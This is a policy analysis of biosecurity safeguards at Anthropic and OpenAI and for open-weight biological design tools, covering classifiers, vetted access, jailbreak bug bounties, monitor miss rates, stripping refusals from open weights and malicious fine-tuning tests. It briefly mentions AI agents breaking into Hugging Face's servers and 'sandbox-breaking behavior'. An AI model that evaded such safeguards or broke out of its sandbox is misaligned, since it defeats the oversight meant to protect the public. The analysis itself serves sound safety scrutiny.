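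The larger omission is the new classifier's false-negative rate. Anthropic says only that it verified the classifier would "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use content. It doesn't give a percentage, the size of the test set or a comparison with the June version. It also says it requires its classifiers to withstand jailbreaks, but it reports no result for the new classifier.

Cutting fallbacks by 85% without letting more dangerous requests through is hard, because the easy way to cut them is to make the filter less sensitive. Anthropic may well have managed it. Its account of how it rewrote the constitution is plausible, and since dual-use work stayed blocked, an attacker would still have to disguise a request as something quite elementary. Anthropic may also have kept some results private to avoid helping attackers, but a single overall miss rate would have revealed little about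 how to beat the filter and would have let outsiders judge the trade-off.

### Anthropic's case for releasing early

Anthropic says that blocking biology broadly was the quickest way to get Fable 5 to most of its users, such as programmers and analysts, while it worked on a better filter. It says the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for "weeks or months". Anthropic expected the block to frustrate legitimate biologists but accepted this because misuse of such a model in biology could be catastrophic.

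The dates roughly support this estimate. The better classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, so waiting for it would have delayed the release by about two months. The early release gave users less extra time with the model than that, because it was unavailable for part of the period. But releasing early may also have helped Anthropic improve the classifier sooner. Anthropic said at launch that it would keep 30 days of traffic from its Mythos-class models, partly to identify and reduce false positives, and it would have had no such traffic from this model before releasing it.

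Anthropic's defence compares only two options and leaves out a third, which was to run the new filter in shadow mode on an existing model before the launch. Anthropic had done this with a different classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.5 the previous December. A month of shadow mode would have shown how often the filter flagged questions from patients and students, and Anthropic could have fixed the most obvious mistakes before the launch. The August post does not mention any such trial.

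The company could also have had vetted access ready for biologists at launch. In June it expected some biomedical researchers and companies to join a trusted-access programme "in the coming weeks", but it did not announce the first participants until 1 September, twelve weeks after launch. During those twelve weeks, biologists could use Fable 5 to write code or summarise a budget, but most could not use it for biology. They bore most of the burden of an arrangement that mainly benefited other people.

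Anthropic's choice still looks defensible for the first few weeks, because it could correct an over-broad filter later and blocked users had a decent model to fall back on. The case weakens the longer professional research stays blocked, because the "weeks or months" argument supports only a temporary measure. Whether the block was temporary for working biologists depended on the access programme.

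### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic developed the Life Sciences Verification Program, its trusted-access scheme for biologists, with the US government. Accepted professionals can use Mythos 5.1, which is identical to Fable 5.1 except that its safeguards are meant to permit professional research and development. According to a short description beside Anthropic's August post, the programme also covers Opus and Sonnet models, with looser biology settings than the public gets. That could matter a good deal to biologists, because SecureBio found in its October tests that the public version of Opus 5.5 also blocked a lot of ordinary biology.

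Access to a Mythos model does not automatically include its biology capabilities. The security organisations that received Mythos 5 in June got a version with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. At the time, Anthropic planned a separate version for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity ones left on. In September it described a more cautious plan, with safeguards designed for professional work and every other safeguard left in place. Vetted scientists may therefore still have some requests blocked.

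The September announcement does not state how many people had enrolled, what checks they had passed, how long an approval lasts or which biology requests remain off limits. Anthropic intended to expand the programme to the wider life-science community, but the announcement reports no results from the first participants and does not specify what those results would have to show before the next group could join.

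The evidence about the model itself was somewhat fuller. Anthropic had experts try to get dangerous help from Mythos 5.1, ran automated tests, and held an exercise in which PhD biologists worked with AI specialists to see whether the model could match human experts. It concluded that the existing safeguards were still appropriate. The company gave outside groups a near-final version to examine for some other risks, such as the model acting on its own. It has disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, even though those risks are the reason for the block.

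Access was limited at first. IntuitionLabs described the programme as invite-only in early September, and Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations while it worked with the government on extending access in the US and abroad. A vaccine researcher in Nairobi or Copenhagen therefore could not get access, however good her credentials. On 27 August, Anthropic had offered scientists around the world 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for a year, but Fable still sent life-science research requests to an Opus model.

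After a user gains access, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. It is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automated checks on prompts and answers stored on the customer's own infrastructure. That could suit a drug company that does not want to leave details of an unpatented molecule with Anthropic. Until the system is ready, some cybersecurity customers may keep an existing arrangement under which Anthropic stores nothing. Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists using Mythos 5.2.

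Under the new system, the customer carries out any human review by default. This should work well when the threat is one dishonest employee, but it is less reassuring when the threat is the organisation itself. Anthropic has met a possible example of the second case. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, describes a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic found a link to a military research institute. The request came through an intermediary platform that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, and after Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned with new identities.

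The classifier blocked that request in May 2026, before any of the changes described here. The request still illustrates a risk for a vetting programme, because someone willing to invent a civilian affiliation for a grant application could do the same on an access form. Limiting early access to US organisations and involving the government probably make such deception harder, but the restriction to US organisations also excludes many honest scientists for reasons unrelated to their work.

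### Fable 5.2 and the fallback model

By November, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If nearly all of Fable 5.1's blocks were in those two subjects, these figures imply that roughly a quarter were in biology.

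If August's 85% reduction applied only to elementary questions, as Anthropic said in September, it can't be combined with the 40% reduction to conclude that only 9% of the original biology blocks remain. If Anthropic measured live traffic, the number of blocks could also have fallen without any change to the filter, because biologists who have learned that Fable will not help them may have stopped asking.

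Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. Help Net Security reports this claim without any measurement to support it, so the gap in the August evidence remains. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and sends them to Opus 5.

Life-science organisations can now apply to the verification programme for access to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic describes the users as vetted organisations and does not repeat the earlier restriction to the United States. Scientists elsewhere may therefore be eligible, but Anthropic does not say so explicitly on the page. As of mid-November, the programme was still the only route to the model's full abilities in biology.

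The remaining block seems to hinder scientists only a little overall. On the same test of scientific research tasks as before, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where the safeguards stepped in. However, the test covers more than biology, so the difference could still be large for a virologist. The abilities that the block restricts are also still growing. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 correctly predicted the structures of 28 out of 34 viral protein shells.

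The protection from a fallback depends on how much weaker the second model is. Singh describes another case from Anthropic's September report on misuse, in which a researcher outside the United States used Claude for several weeks to plan work on bird flu. Anthropic says its classifiers kept the researcher from using its more capable models. The researcher continued the work with weaker ones, exchanging thousands of messages that helped with planning, data analysis and writing. The project was at an early stage and could have had a legitimate purpose, and Business Standard notes that Anthropic's claims about biological weapons met some scepticism.

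The weaker models are also improving quickly. In Anthropic's November results for protein design, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 and 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. Protein design is used mainly in medicine, and this one test does not measure how well a model could help with a weapon. But the result suggests that a model's place in Anthropic's product range is an unreliable guide to its ability in biology, which may be one reason why Fable 5.2 falls back to the older Opus 5.

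Between June and August, Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback model for biology requests. This gave blocked users a newer model without changing what the classifier blocks. Anthropic says that Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and could not help a malicious user as much, but the August post gives no measurement of the difference.

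## OpenAI's life-science models: vetted users first

Like Anthropic, OpenAI filters biology in its public models, but in April 2026 it introduced a separate model for life scientists, available only to organisations it had vetted.

Both measures follow from a position OpenAI took in June 2025, when it expected its next models to reach its High threshold in biology. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company said it was unacceptable to wait and see whether an attack happened before deciding how strong the safeguards should be, and promised to give vetted institutions the most helpful versions of its models. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an OpenAI official said the company needed "near perfection" and human reviewers who could quickly catch whatever the automated systems missed.

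By then OpenAI had put early versions of the safeguards on weaker models such as o3, which was below High, and used the experience to improve the software and fix problems in its human review. Mistakes at that stage mattered less because the models could do less harm.

### ChatGPT agent and the "High" decision

ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology. It can browse websites, run code and do multi-step research. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution because previous models had already been close to the threshold. Each improvement since then had looked minor, but OpenAI thought that several together could put a model over the threshold.

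The test results were mixed. SecureBio gave the agent ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, it did no better than earlier models. Seven outside experts thought it could substantially help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, but they also found errors that could make a semi-experienced person waste months of work and thousands of dollars. It is hard to apply a threshold about novices to these findings, because the experts saw the clearest gains for people who already had laboratory experience.

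The decision triggered several protections:

- OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to give no detailed, practical help on dual-use topics.
- A fast classifier checks all of the agent's traffic for biology. It passes anything relevant to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether the user may see the answer.
- Automated systems and biothreat experts look for users who seem to be trying to create a threat. OpenAI bans them and may tell the police in extreme cases.
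- A repair team reproduces and fixes jailbreaks, including any that outsiders report through a bug bounty.
- Extra security controls make it harder to steal a version of the model that lacks refusals.

OpenAI's dual-use category covers most practical help with modifying or growing a virus, even for a vaccine. OpenAI therefore knew it would block legitimate work, and said at launch that it was building a trusted-access programme that would offer a less restricted agent.

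The published scores were well short of near perfection. With training alone, the model gave safe answers to 87.9% of the prompts biologists had written to defeat that training, up from 77.9% for an earlier model, o4-mini. On a separate set of difficult examples, the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous material, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. If the two layers failed independently at these rates, roughly 2% of such prompts would get past both. The real figure could be higher, because a prompt that gets past the model's training may also get past the monitor. It could also be lower, because OpenAI filled the monitor's test with cases an earlier version had missed.

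OpenAI relies on account bans to make up some of the difference. It assumes in its threat model that an attacker would have to question the model for weeks or months, which would give reviewers many chances to notice.

*Risky Business*, an assessment by the non-profit security organisation NTI, called the High classification a significant step. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary from the week after the launch, criticised OpenAI for not saying whether it met its own High standard for security, and added that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim that it did. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card records the same precautionary decision for the company's next main reasoning model, so High soon became the normal classification for its best models.

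### What the bug bounty can show

OpenAI also pays outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak in its biological safeguards. The terms have changed since the first round, which OpenAI announced in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025).

| Model | Timing | Questions that one jailbreak must answer | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Testing from 29 July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | Testing from 16 September 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
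| GPT-5.5 | Applications from 23 April 2026 | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| GPT-5.6 | From July 2026, with no end date | Not stated | $50,000 |

Participants must apply or be invited, and they sign a non-disclosure agreement. They must start from a clean chat and use a single prompt to get every answer. From the second round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), they also had to avoid setting off the moderation system. The first two rounds offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several different prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) dropped that prize and limited testing to the desktop version of the company's coding tool, Codex. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the top prize.

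The first bounty round could not have informed the decision to launch ChatGPT agent, because testing began twelve days after the release. OpenAI instead used earlier attacks by expert testers and a review by its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal leaders. A later bounty could still serve as a gate if OpenAI said what result would make it restrict a model already on sale, but none of the announcements mentions one.

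OpenAI does not appear to have published any findings from the bounty, including how many people took part or whether anyone won. The larger prize could mean that nobody had succeeded and OpenAI wanted to attract better attackers, or that people had succeeded and it wanted more of them to report what they found. Anthropic disclosed far more about its public demonstration, publishing the number of participants, their estimated hours and the four winning attempts. OpenAI has good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, but it could publish such totals without revealing it.

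### Who can use GPT-Rosalind

GPT-Rosalind is a reasoning model for biology, drug discovery and medical research. OpenAI launched it as a preview for US companies and then widened access several times.

| Date (2026) | Who could apply |
|---|---|
| 16 April | Qualified enterprise customers in the United States |
| May | Selected US government and allied partners, and developers of defensive tools worldwide |
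| Early June | Eligible organisations worldwide, with a new version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
| 11 September | Eligible organisations worldwide, as the model leaves preview |
| By November | Organisations apply for one of two tiers, and US university laboratories have a separate route |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) asks applicants to show that their research has a clear public benefit, that they have sound governance and that they can control who uses the model. The application form, *Request access*, requires an organisation to have a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff and a named person responsible for safety. The organisation must give access only to people with an approved need, remove that access promptly when the need ends, and protect accounts from theft. The person applying must pass a government ID check.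 OpenAI also verifies the business and runs compliance checks, except on government applicants.

The vetting matters so much because OpenAI removed other safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes trusted access as the primary safeguard. OpenAI trained this version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although it should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. On OpenAI's public models, automated monitors block unsafe answers in real time. The company chose not to run them on this model and looks for misuse afterwards instead.

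GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is only moderately more capable than GPT-5.5, the general model OpenAI built it from. It scored 63.2% on a test of laboratory problems, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not train it specifically on virology, and expected it to do worse on virology and threat-creation tests than GPT-5.5 Pro, a general model that uses about ten times as much computing. Vetted scientists probably gain more from the model answering requests that GPT-5.5 would refuse than from its extra ability.

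This means only the model's own judgement can stop a dangerous answer before a user reads it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its answers when its filters were removed. GPT-Rosalind is a different model and may behave better, but OpenAI trained it to be more forthcoming about biology.

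OpenAI has since divided access more finely. Its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the current rules, which set two tiers. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments. It uses Rosalind 5.5, with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring than the Research tier. The Research tier is for frontier work, and a limited set of the organisations approved for it can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Discovery customers have to pass another review to move up to the Research tier. Below both tiers, a separate programme gives vetted organisations access to OpenAI's general models for biology.

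For the first two weeks, the new model also stays off in enterprise workspaces unless an administrator switches it on for approved users. This gives companies time to set permissions correctly, but no test determines when this period ends.

### Rosalind Biodefense and the case for defenders first

Rosalind Biodefense is OpenAI's programme for people who build defences against outbreaks and biological attacks. The company pays for their access to GPT-Rosalind and helps them get started. It wants projects such as disease modelling, early detection and the screening of DNA orders. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also announces extended access for selected US government and allied partners with public-health or biodefence missions.

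The first participants include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which makes software that screens DNA orders by what a sequence does. This could help the software recognise designs missing from existing databases. Another participant, the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is studying whether the model can help find and test possible medical countermeasures. A third, CEPI, is an international coalition that funds vaccine development and wants to speed up work on vaccines against epidemics.

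OpenAI argues that advanced AI should give defenders a meaningful advantage. Part of the reasoning is that other developers will probably match today's best models, and some attackers may eventually get similar help. If defenders start using these models earlier, they may have better detection and treatments in place by then.

But a few months of early access may not be enough. OpenAI's launch post says that a new US drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to go from the choice of a biological target to approval. A model could shorten the early research, but developers would still need laboratory work, clinical trials and regulatory approval. The argument works better for screening software, which a company can update and distribute much faster than a vaccine. It also weakens as competing models improve, especially open-weight models, which OpenAI has also released.

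OpenAI gave drug developers in general access before it gave special priority to defence. It was already working with Amgen, Moderna and other commercial customers in April, about a month before it launched the biodefence programme. The two groups overlap, since some of those companies make vaccines. OpenAI has not announced a later stage at which the general public would receive GPT-Rosalind.

A stronger reason to give defenders access is that the public filters block information they need. Someone developing a vaccine may need detailed help with a virus even if no attacker ever gains access to a comparable model. OpenAI could justify the exemption on those grounds without showing that a head start makes the world safer. There is still little evidence for a head start, since the launch announcement consists mostly of plans. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, for instance, "intends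 to integrate" the model into its protein-engineering work.

The largest public commitment to this approach came in October 2026, when the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, a reprint of the government's text, describes an independent non-profit that will first work on early detection, vaccines and treatments. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports that the government will spend another £65 million on surveillance and countermeasures.

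The lab could be a good test of the argument because it might show whether early access produces defences that people use. Its published mission does not include vetting OpenAI's customers or deciding when to widen access. According to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026), evaluating advanced models remains the job of the AI Security Institute, which received extra money in the same announcement. The new lab will also depend heavily on credits from companies whose models contribute to the risk it studies. That need not compromise its research, but it would make it awkward for the lab to judge those companies' safeguards.

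### Who is left out, and what vetting can miss

OpenAI approves organisations, so a scientist working alone cannot easily qualify. Small companies may also struggle, because a firm with six employees is unlikely to have a formal programme for detecting insider threats. Large drug companies already have compliance departments and secure computer systems. The rules therefore favour institutions that can document their controls, which may not have the best ideas.

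OpenAI has reduced some of these gaps. Laboratories at US universities can apply through an academic plan that includes free seats, but the plan does not let them connect the model to their own software. Laboratories elsewhere need a business or enterprise agreement, or a defensive project that OpenAI agrees to sponsor. Anyone can use the free life-science plugin with OpenAI's general models, but those models keep their biology safeguards.

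Credentials are also weak evidence of intent. An ID check can establish who someone is, and a university post shows that an institution hired them, but neither shows how they will use the model's answers. Some applicants may also lie about their affiliation.

OpenAI keeps checking customers after approving them. It compares what they do with the purpose they gave, and it may ask specialists to review activity that looks risky. This could expose a cancer laboratory that starts asking how to grow dangerous viruses, but it would be much less useful against a virologist whose approved project already involves them. OpenAI also acknowledges that its review depends on how the customer uses the model and what information the company can see.

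Stolen accounts are a more practical problem. OpenAI listed account takeover among the threats to ChatGPT agent in 2025, and it now forbids GPT-Rosalind customers to share credentials or offer the model to outsiders through their own products. Administrators can also leave access open by mistake. OpenAI warns that switching off a permission in one role does not remove a user's access if another role grants it.

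OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which sets out the terms of the programme for general models, requires customers to report suspected or actual unauthorised access within 24 hours. If a laboratory takes a month to discover a theft, the thief has had access to the model for a month, even if the laboratory reports it the same day. Undetected access to GPT-Rosalind is riskier than undetected access to a public model, because the thief would face fewer refusals and no real-time filter.

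### Conditions for widening or withdrawing access

OpenAI has published grounds for withdrawing access, but they are broad. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, they include signs of work on weapons, malicious hacking, unauthorised access and use that differs materially from the approved purpose. OpenAI also watches for customers who leave security problems unresolved or stop maintaining the required controls. It may respond by adding monitoring, asking for information, requiring fixes, or narrowing or revoking access.

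None of these grounds includes a number or deadline. In the terms for its general models, OpenAI reserves the right to suspend or end access at its sole discretion. This sensibly lets it act quickly when it suspects misuse, but an honest laboratory cannot predict how the company would treat a false alarm. The published terms do not describe an appeal to anyone outside OpenAI.

OpenAI appears to have published no conditions for widening access to new groups. Applicants know roughly what the company expects of them, but it has not said publicly what the first US customers had to show before it opened the programme worldwide about seven weeks later. The Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, so the June release passed an internal review. OpenAI has not said whether the group looked at misuse during the US preview, how many applications the company had rejected or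 whether it had revoked anyone's access.

IT Brief New Zealand's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reported the expansion of access worldwide and the more capable model together. If misuse had increased that summer, OpenAI would have struggled to tell whether the new customers or the new model had caused it.

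## Biological design tools and open weights: a release that cannot be recalled

OpenAI can cut off a GPT-Rosalind customer because it keeps the model under its control. A developer that publishes a model's weights (its parameters) gives up this ability, because anyone can then run the model privately, alter it and pass it on. Makers of biological design tools often feel pressure to publish the weights, because most scientific journals and many funders require researchers to share data and tools openly.

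### Why publishing the weights is the last stage

Publishing the weights has to come last because a developer cannot restrict access afterwards. Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in their NTI report, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, that users can also remove any safeguards the developer built into a fully open design tool.

General language models have the same weakness. In a 2026 study, Steph Guerra's team at RAND found that refusals were cheap and easy to remove from a few open-weight models whose abilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models. Guerra gave no figure for the cost, but she thinks many capable actors could remove the refusals. She also warns that it is very hard to test the whole path from a model's answers to an attack. The study is therefore better evidence that the safeguards are weak than that an attack is likely.

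Other evidence supports the finding about safeguards. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts thousands of models altered to remove their refusals. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and judged it only a few months behind leading American models on biology and cybersecurity tasks. Even without alteration, GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Those tasks also have legitimate purposes, so a good model should probably help with some of them, but a model that never refuses is not distinguishing legitimate requests from harmful ones.

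Guerra says researchers have done some work on building safeguards that survive tampering, but that it's unclear whether they will ever succeed.

There are still good reasons to publish weights. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They conceded that the risks were "real and distinct" but argued that open models help defenders and let more people find flaws. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate because the safeguards on Anthropic's models wrongly classified the work as an attack. Similarly, a virologist could turn to an open model if Claude Fable 5 sends their questions to a weaker model.

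*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course in which developers release models in tiers as they demonstrate the models' safety. That requires a serious evaluation before the weights are released, and few developers seem to do one. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released since the start of 2025. Only one family met all four of the standards the paper proposes, and most met none. This is discouraging, even though the standards date from May 2026, after these releases, so no developer had agreed to follow them.

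### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a demanding test before it published gpt-oss, its open-weight language model, in August 2025. It had postponed the release in July to allow more time for safety testing. The company assumed that somebody would remove the model's refusals, so it wanted to know how dangerous it could become afterwards.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) use an approach they call malicious fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a particular kind of task. The team trained one version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, using tasks related to creating threats and giving the model web access. They trained another version for cybersecurity, then compared both with other companies' open models and with closed models.

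The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its High threshold. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but it did not advance much beyond them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead with the release.

This was a real gate because a bad result could have stopped the release before it became irreversible. Much depended on the result. Less than three weeks before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI had released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High in biology, using real-time monitors and account bans to contain the risk. If gpt-oss had reached the same level, OpenAI could not have used those safeguards, since it cannot monitor a model on somebody else's computer.

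The comparison with other open models is less reassuring than the comparison with o3. If five companies each published a model slightly more dangerous than the best open model at the time, each could truthfully say that it had added little danger, even though the five releases together added a lot. A fixed limit such as High avoids this problem, as long as the developer doesn't move it.

The test also reflects what OpenAI's researchers could get out of the model in the summer of 2025. Better training methods or new biological data could make the same weights more capable in 2027, and OpenAI could not tighten access in response. Transformer adds that no shared standards guide release decisions, which rest entirely on the developer's judgement. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with refusals removed have appeared since the release, much as the researchers assumed in their test.

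### Evo 2 and the viruses it never saw

The developers of Evo 2, the open-weight model trained on DNA from across the living world, tried to limit the danger earlier, by leaving some genomes out of the training data. They excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept viruses that infect only bacteria. The closest thing to a gate was the test of whether this safeguard had worked.

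Many of the experts consulted for *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, an earlier NTI report (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2024), had doubted that it would, because design tools are meant to perform well on things they haven't seen. The original Evo model had the same exclusion, but by late 2024 nobody had tested how well the model handled the missing viruses. The report cites an experiment in which the developers of OpenFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, removed broad groups of protein shapes from the training data and found that the program could still predict them fairly well.

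The exclusion had a much clearer effect on Evo 2. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was poor at predicting how mutations would affect viruses that infect humans. ESM3, a protein model whose developers had left out viral proteins, also became noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses. One likely reason for the difference is that all proteins fold according to similar rules, so a program can learn those rules from harmless examples. How well a particular virus survives and spreads may depend on details that appear only in data about similar viruses.

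The exclusion was less effective once people could retrain the model. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on human-infecting viruses from the excluded group. The retrained model made better predictions about human-infecting viruses it had not seen. It also better predicted which variants of the virus that causes COVID-19 would escape immunity.

These results concern prediction, so they do not show that the retrained model could design a working virus. Improving on the original Evo 2 also does not mean that the model became as good as one trained on viruses from the start. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that, if the missing data are public, leaving them out slows or deters attackers but does not block a determined one. GovAI also expects language models to help people undo such safeguards, so the delay could shrink.

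OpenAI's test suited an open release better because it measured what gpt-oss could do after being trained as an attacker might train it. The tests of Evo 2's data exclusion that accompanied the model covered it only as its developers released it. Researchers retrained Evo 2 after its weights were public, so their findings could influence only later models.

### NTI's framework for managed access

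Developers can share a biological design tool without publishing all of it. Google DeepMind lets anyone use its protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 through its servers, but gives the weights only to people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. The company behind ESM3 hosts the model and openly publishes a smaller version for academic research.

Carter and Butchello turn this sort of arrangement into a general scheme, based on interviews and a workshop with developers and biosecurity experts. A developer first rates how dangerous its tool could be, from 1 to 4, and then decides how much of the tool to hand over. It can provide the full model (code, training data and weights) or host the model and let users send it requests. Providing the full model needs stricter checks because nobody can supervise its use.

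| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A general model of many proteins or genomes, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a common gene-therapy virus to avoid existing immunity, and is unlikely to work on other viruses | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
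| 4, high | Learns from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new experimental data on how variants behave | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

Developers can't always protect a model by withholding only its weights. If they publish the code and the training data, a competent person with enough computing power can train an equivalent model. For a small design tool, this may be affordable.

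The checks become stricter as the access becomes riskier. To establish that a user is identifiable and legitimate, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. If access also requires a reason, the user has to prove their identity more firmly, for instance through a video call or government ID, and show some connection to the scientific community, such as publications or conference attendance. If access is for a specific project, the developer also examines the plans and might check the grant or speak to a colleague at the user's institution.

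These demands are less strict than OpenAI's conditions for GPT-Rosalind, which require an organisation to have formal controls against misuse by its own staff. Carter and Butchello deliberately leave room for judgement, so a reasonable explanation can replace some of the usual evidence. This helps a competent scientist at a new institute in a poor country, but it could also help a convincing liar, and a developer with little experience of vetting may struggle to tell the two apart.

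Licences are meant to limit what users do with the full model once they have it. At level 2, users may share it only with other legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 they may not share it at all. But a licence cannot bring back a leaked copy. Carter and Butchello therefore suggest that developers could keep the weights of riskier tools on protected systems, where approved users can work with them but not download them.

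### How a tool moves between levels

Carter and Butchello do not give a procedure for moving a tool from one level to another. They name three features that could justify a higher level:

- The developers trained or tested the tool with new experimental data, especially large amounts of data on pathogens.
- The tool can produce working designs that differ greatly from anything in nature. Laboratory confirmation of those designs makes the case stronger.
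- The tool works across a wide range of organisms.

They also want developers and biosecurity experts to revisit the levels as technology and knowledge improve. They don't say who should start a review, how often reviews should happen or what result would justify changing a level. They acknowledge that there are no established methods for assigning levels. An accurate assessment needs people who understand how weapons programmes work, and many developers have no access to them.

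The lack of a procedure matters most when a tool turns out to be riskier than its developer thought. Suppose a university publishes a level 1 tool in full, and a year later another laboratory shows that the tool's designs work on dangerous viruses. Experts could reclassify it as level 3, but everyone who wanted a copy would already have one. If the university had hosted the tool instead, it could start checking users the same day. In practice, a tool can move down the scale at any time but can move up only while its developer still controls it.

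Because released weights cannot be recalled, developers have good reason to host a tool first, even when it seems fairly safe. Carter and Butchello also recommend hosting because the developer can notice unusual patterns of requests, and because users do not need their own powerful computers or much technical skill. A hosted tool may therefore reach more scientists than one that is free to download but difficult to run.

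### NTI's pilot projects and BioFirewall

The January 2026 framework grew out of a longer list of ideas. In 2024, Carter and colleagues recommended pilot projects to find out which safeguards for design tools were practical. Three concerned safeguards built into the tools:

- screening requests and designs, and flagging or rejecting the risky ones
- attaching a signed record to each design, so that a company receiving a DNA order could better judge what the customer intended
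- leaving data on viruses and toxins out of training

The other four concerned access. NTI wanted a shared platform for hosting tools, research into how people use them, a written framework for access to tools, and another for access to newly generated data. Carter and Butchello have since written the framework for tools.

*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a prototype of the screening and record-keeping ideas, built by a group at the Vellore Institute of Technology in India. The group believes it is the first working version of NTI's full set of safeguards for the design stage. The software checks plans for editing human DNA, such as those an AI agent might draw up for a gene therapy. It examines what a plan would insert and where in the genome, the kind of edit, the size of the change and whether children could inherit it. It then allows the plan, flags it for review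 or refuses it, and signs a record of the decision.

The test results are mixed. One classifier caught 72% of safe stand-ins for dangerous sequences and wrongly flagged about 1.1% of harmless sequences. The test was small, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from 43% to 89%. The released software uses a simpler method instead of this classifier. BioFirewall's check on where an edit would land was only a little better than chance at identifying genes known to cause cancer when an insertion disturbs them. It scored 0.605 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

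BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If the true rate of wrongful refusal is r, the chance of seeing no refusals in n independent plans is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives an upper limit for r of about 1% when n = 288. However, all 288 plans came from three templates, and with n = 3 the limit is about 63%. Ali and colleagues publish both figures. The right limit is probably somewhere between them, so the test shows very little about how often BioFirewall would wrongly refuse real researchers.

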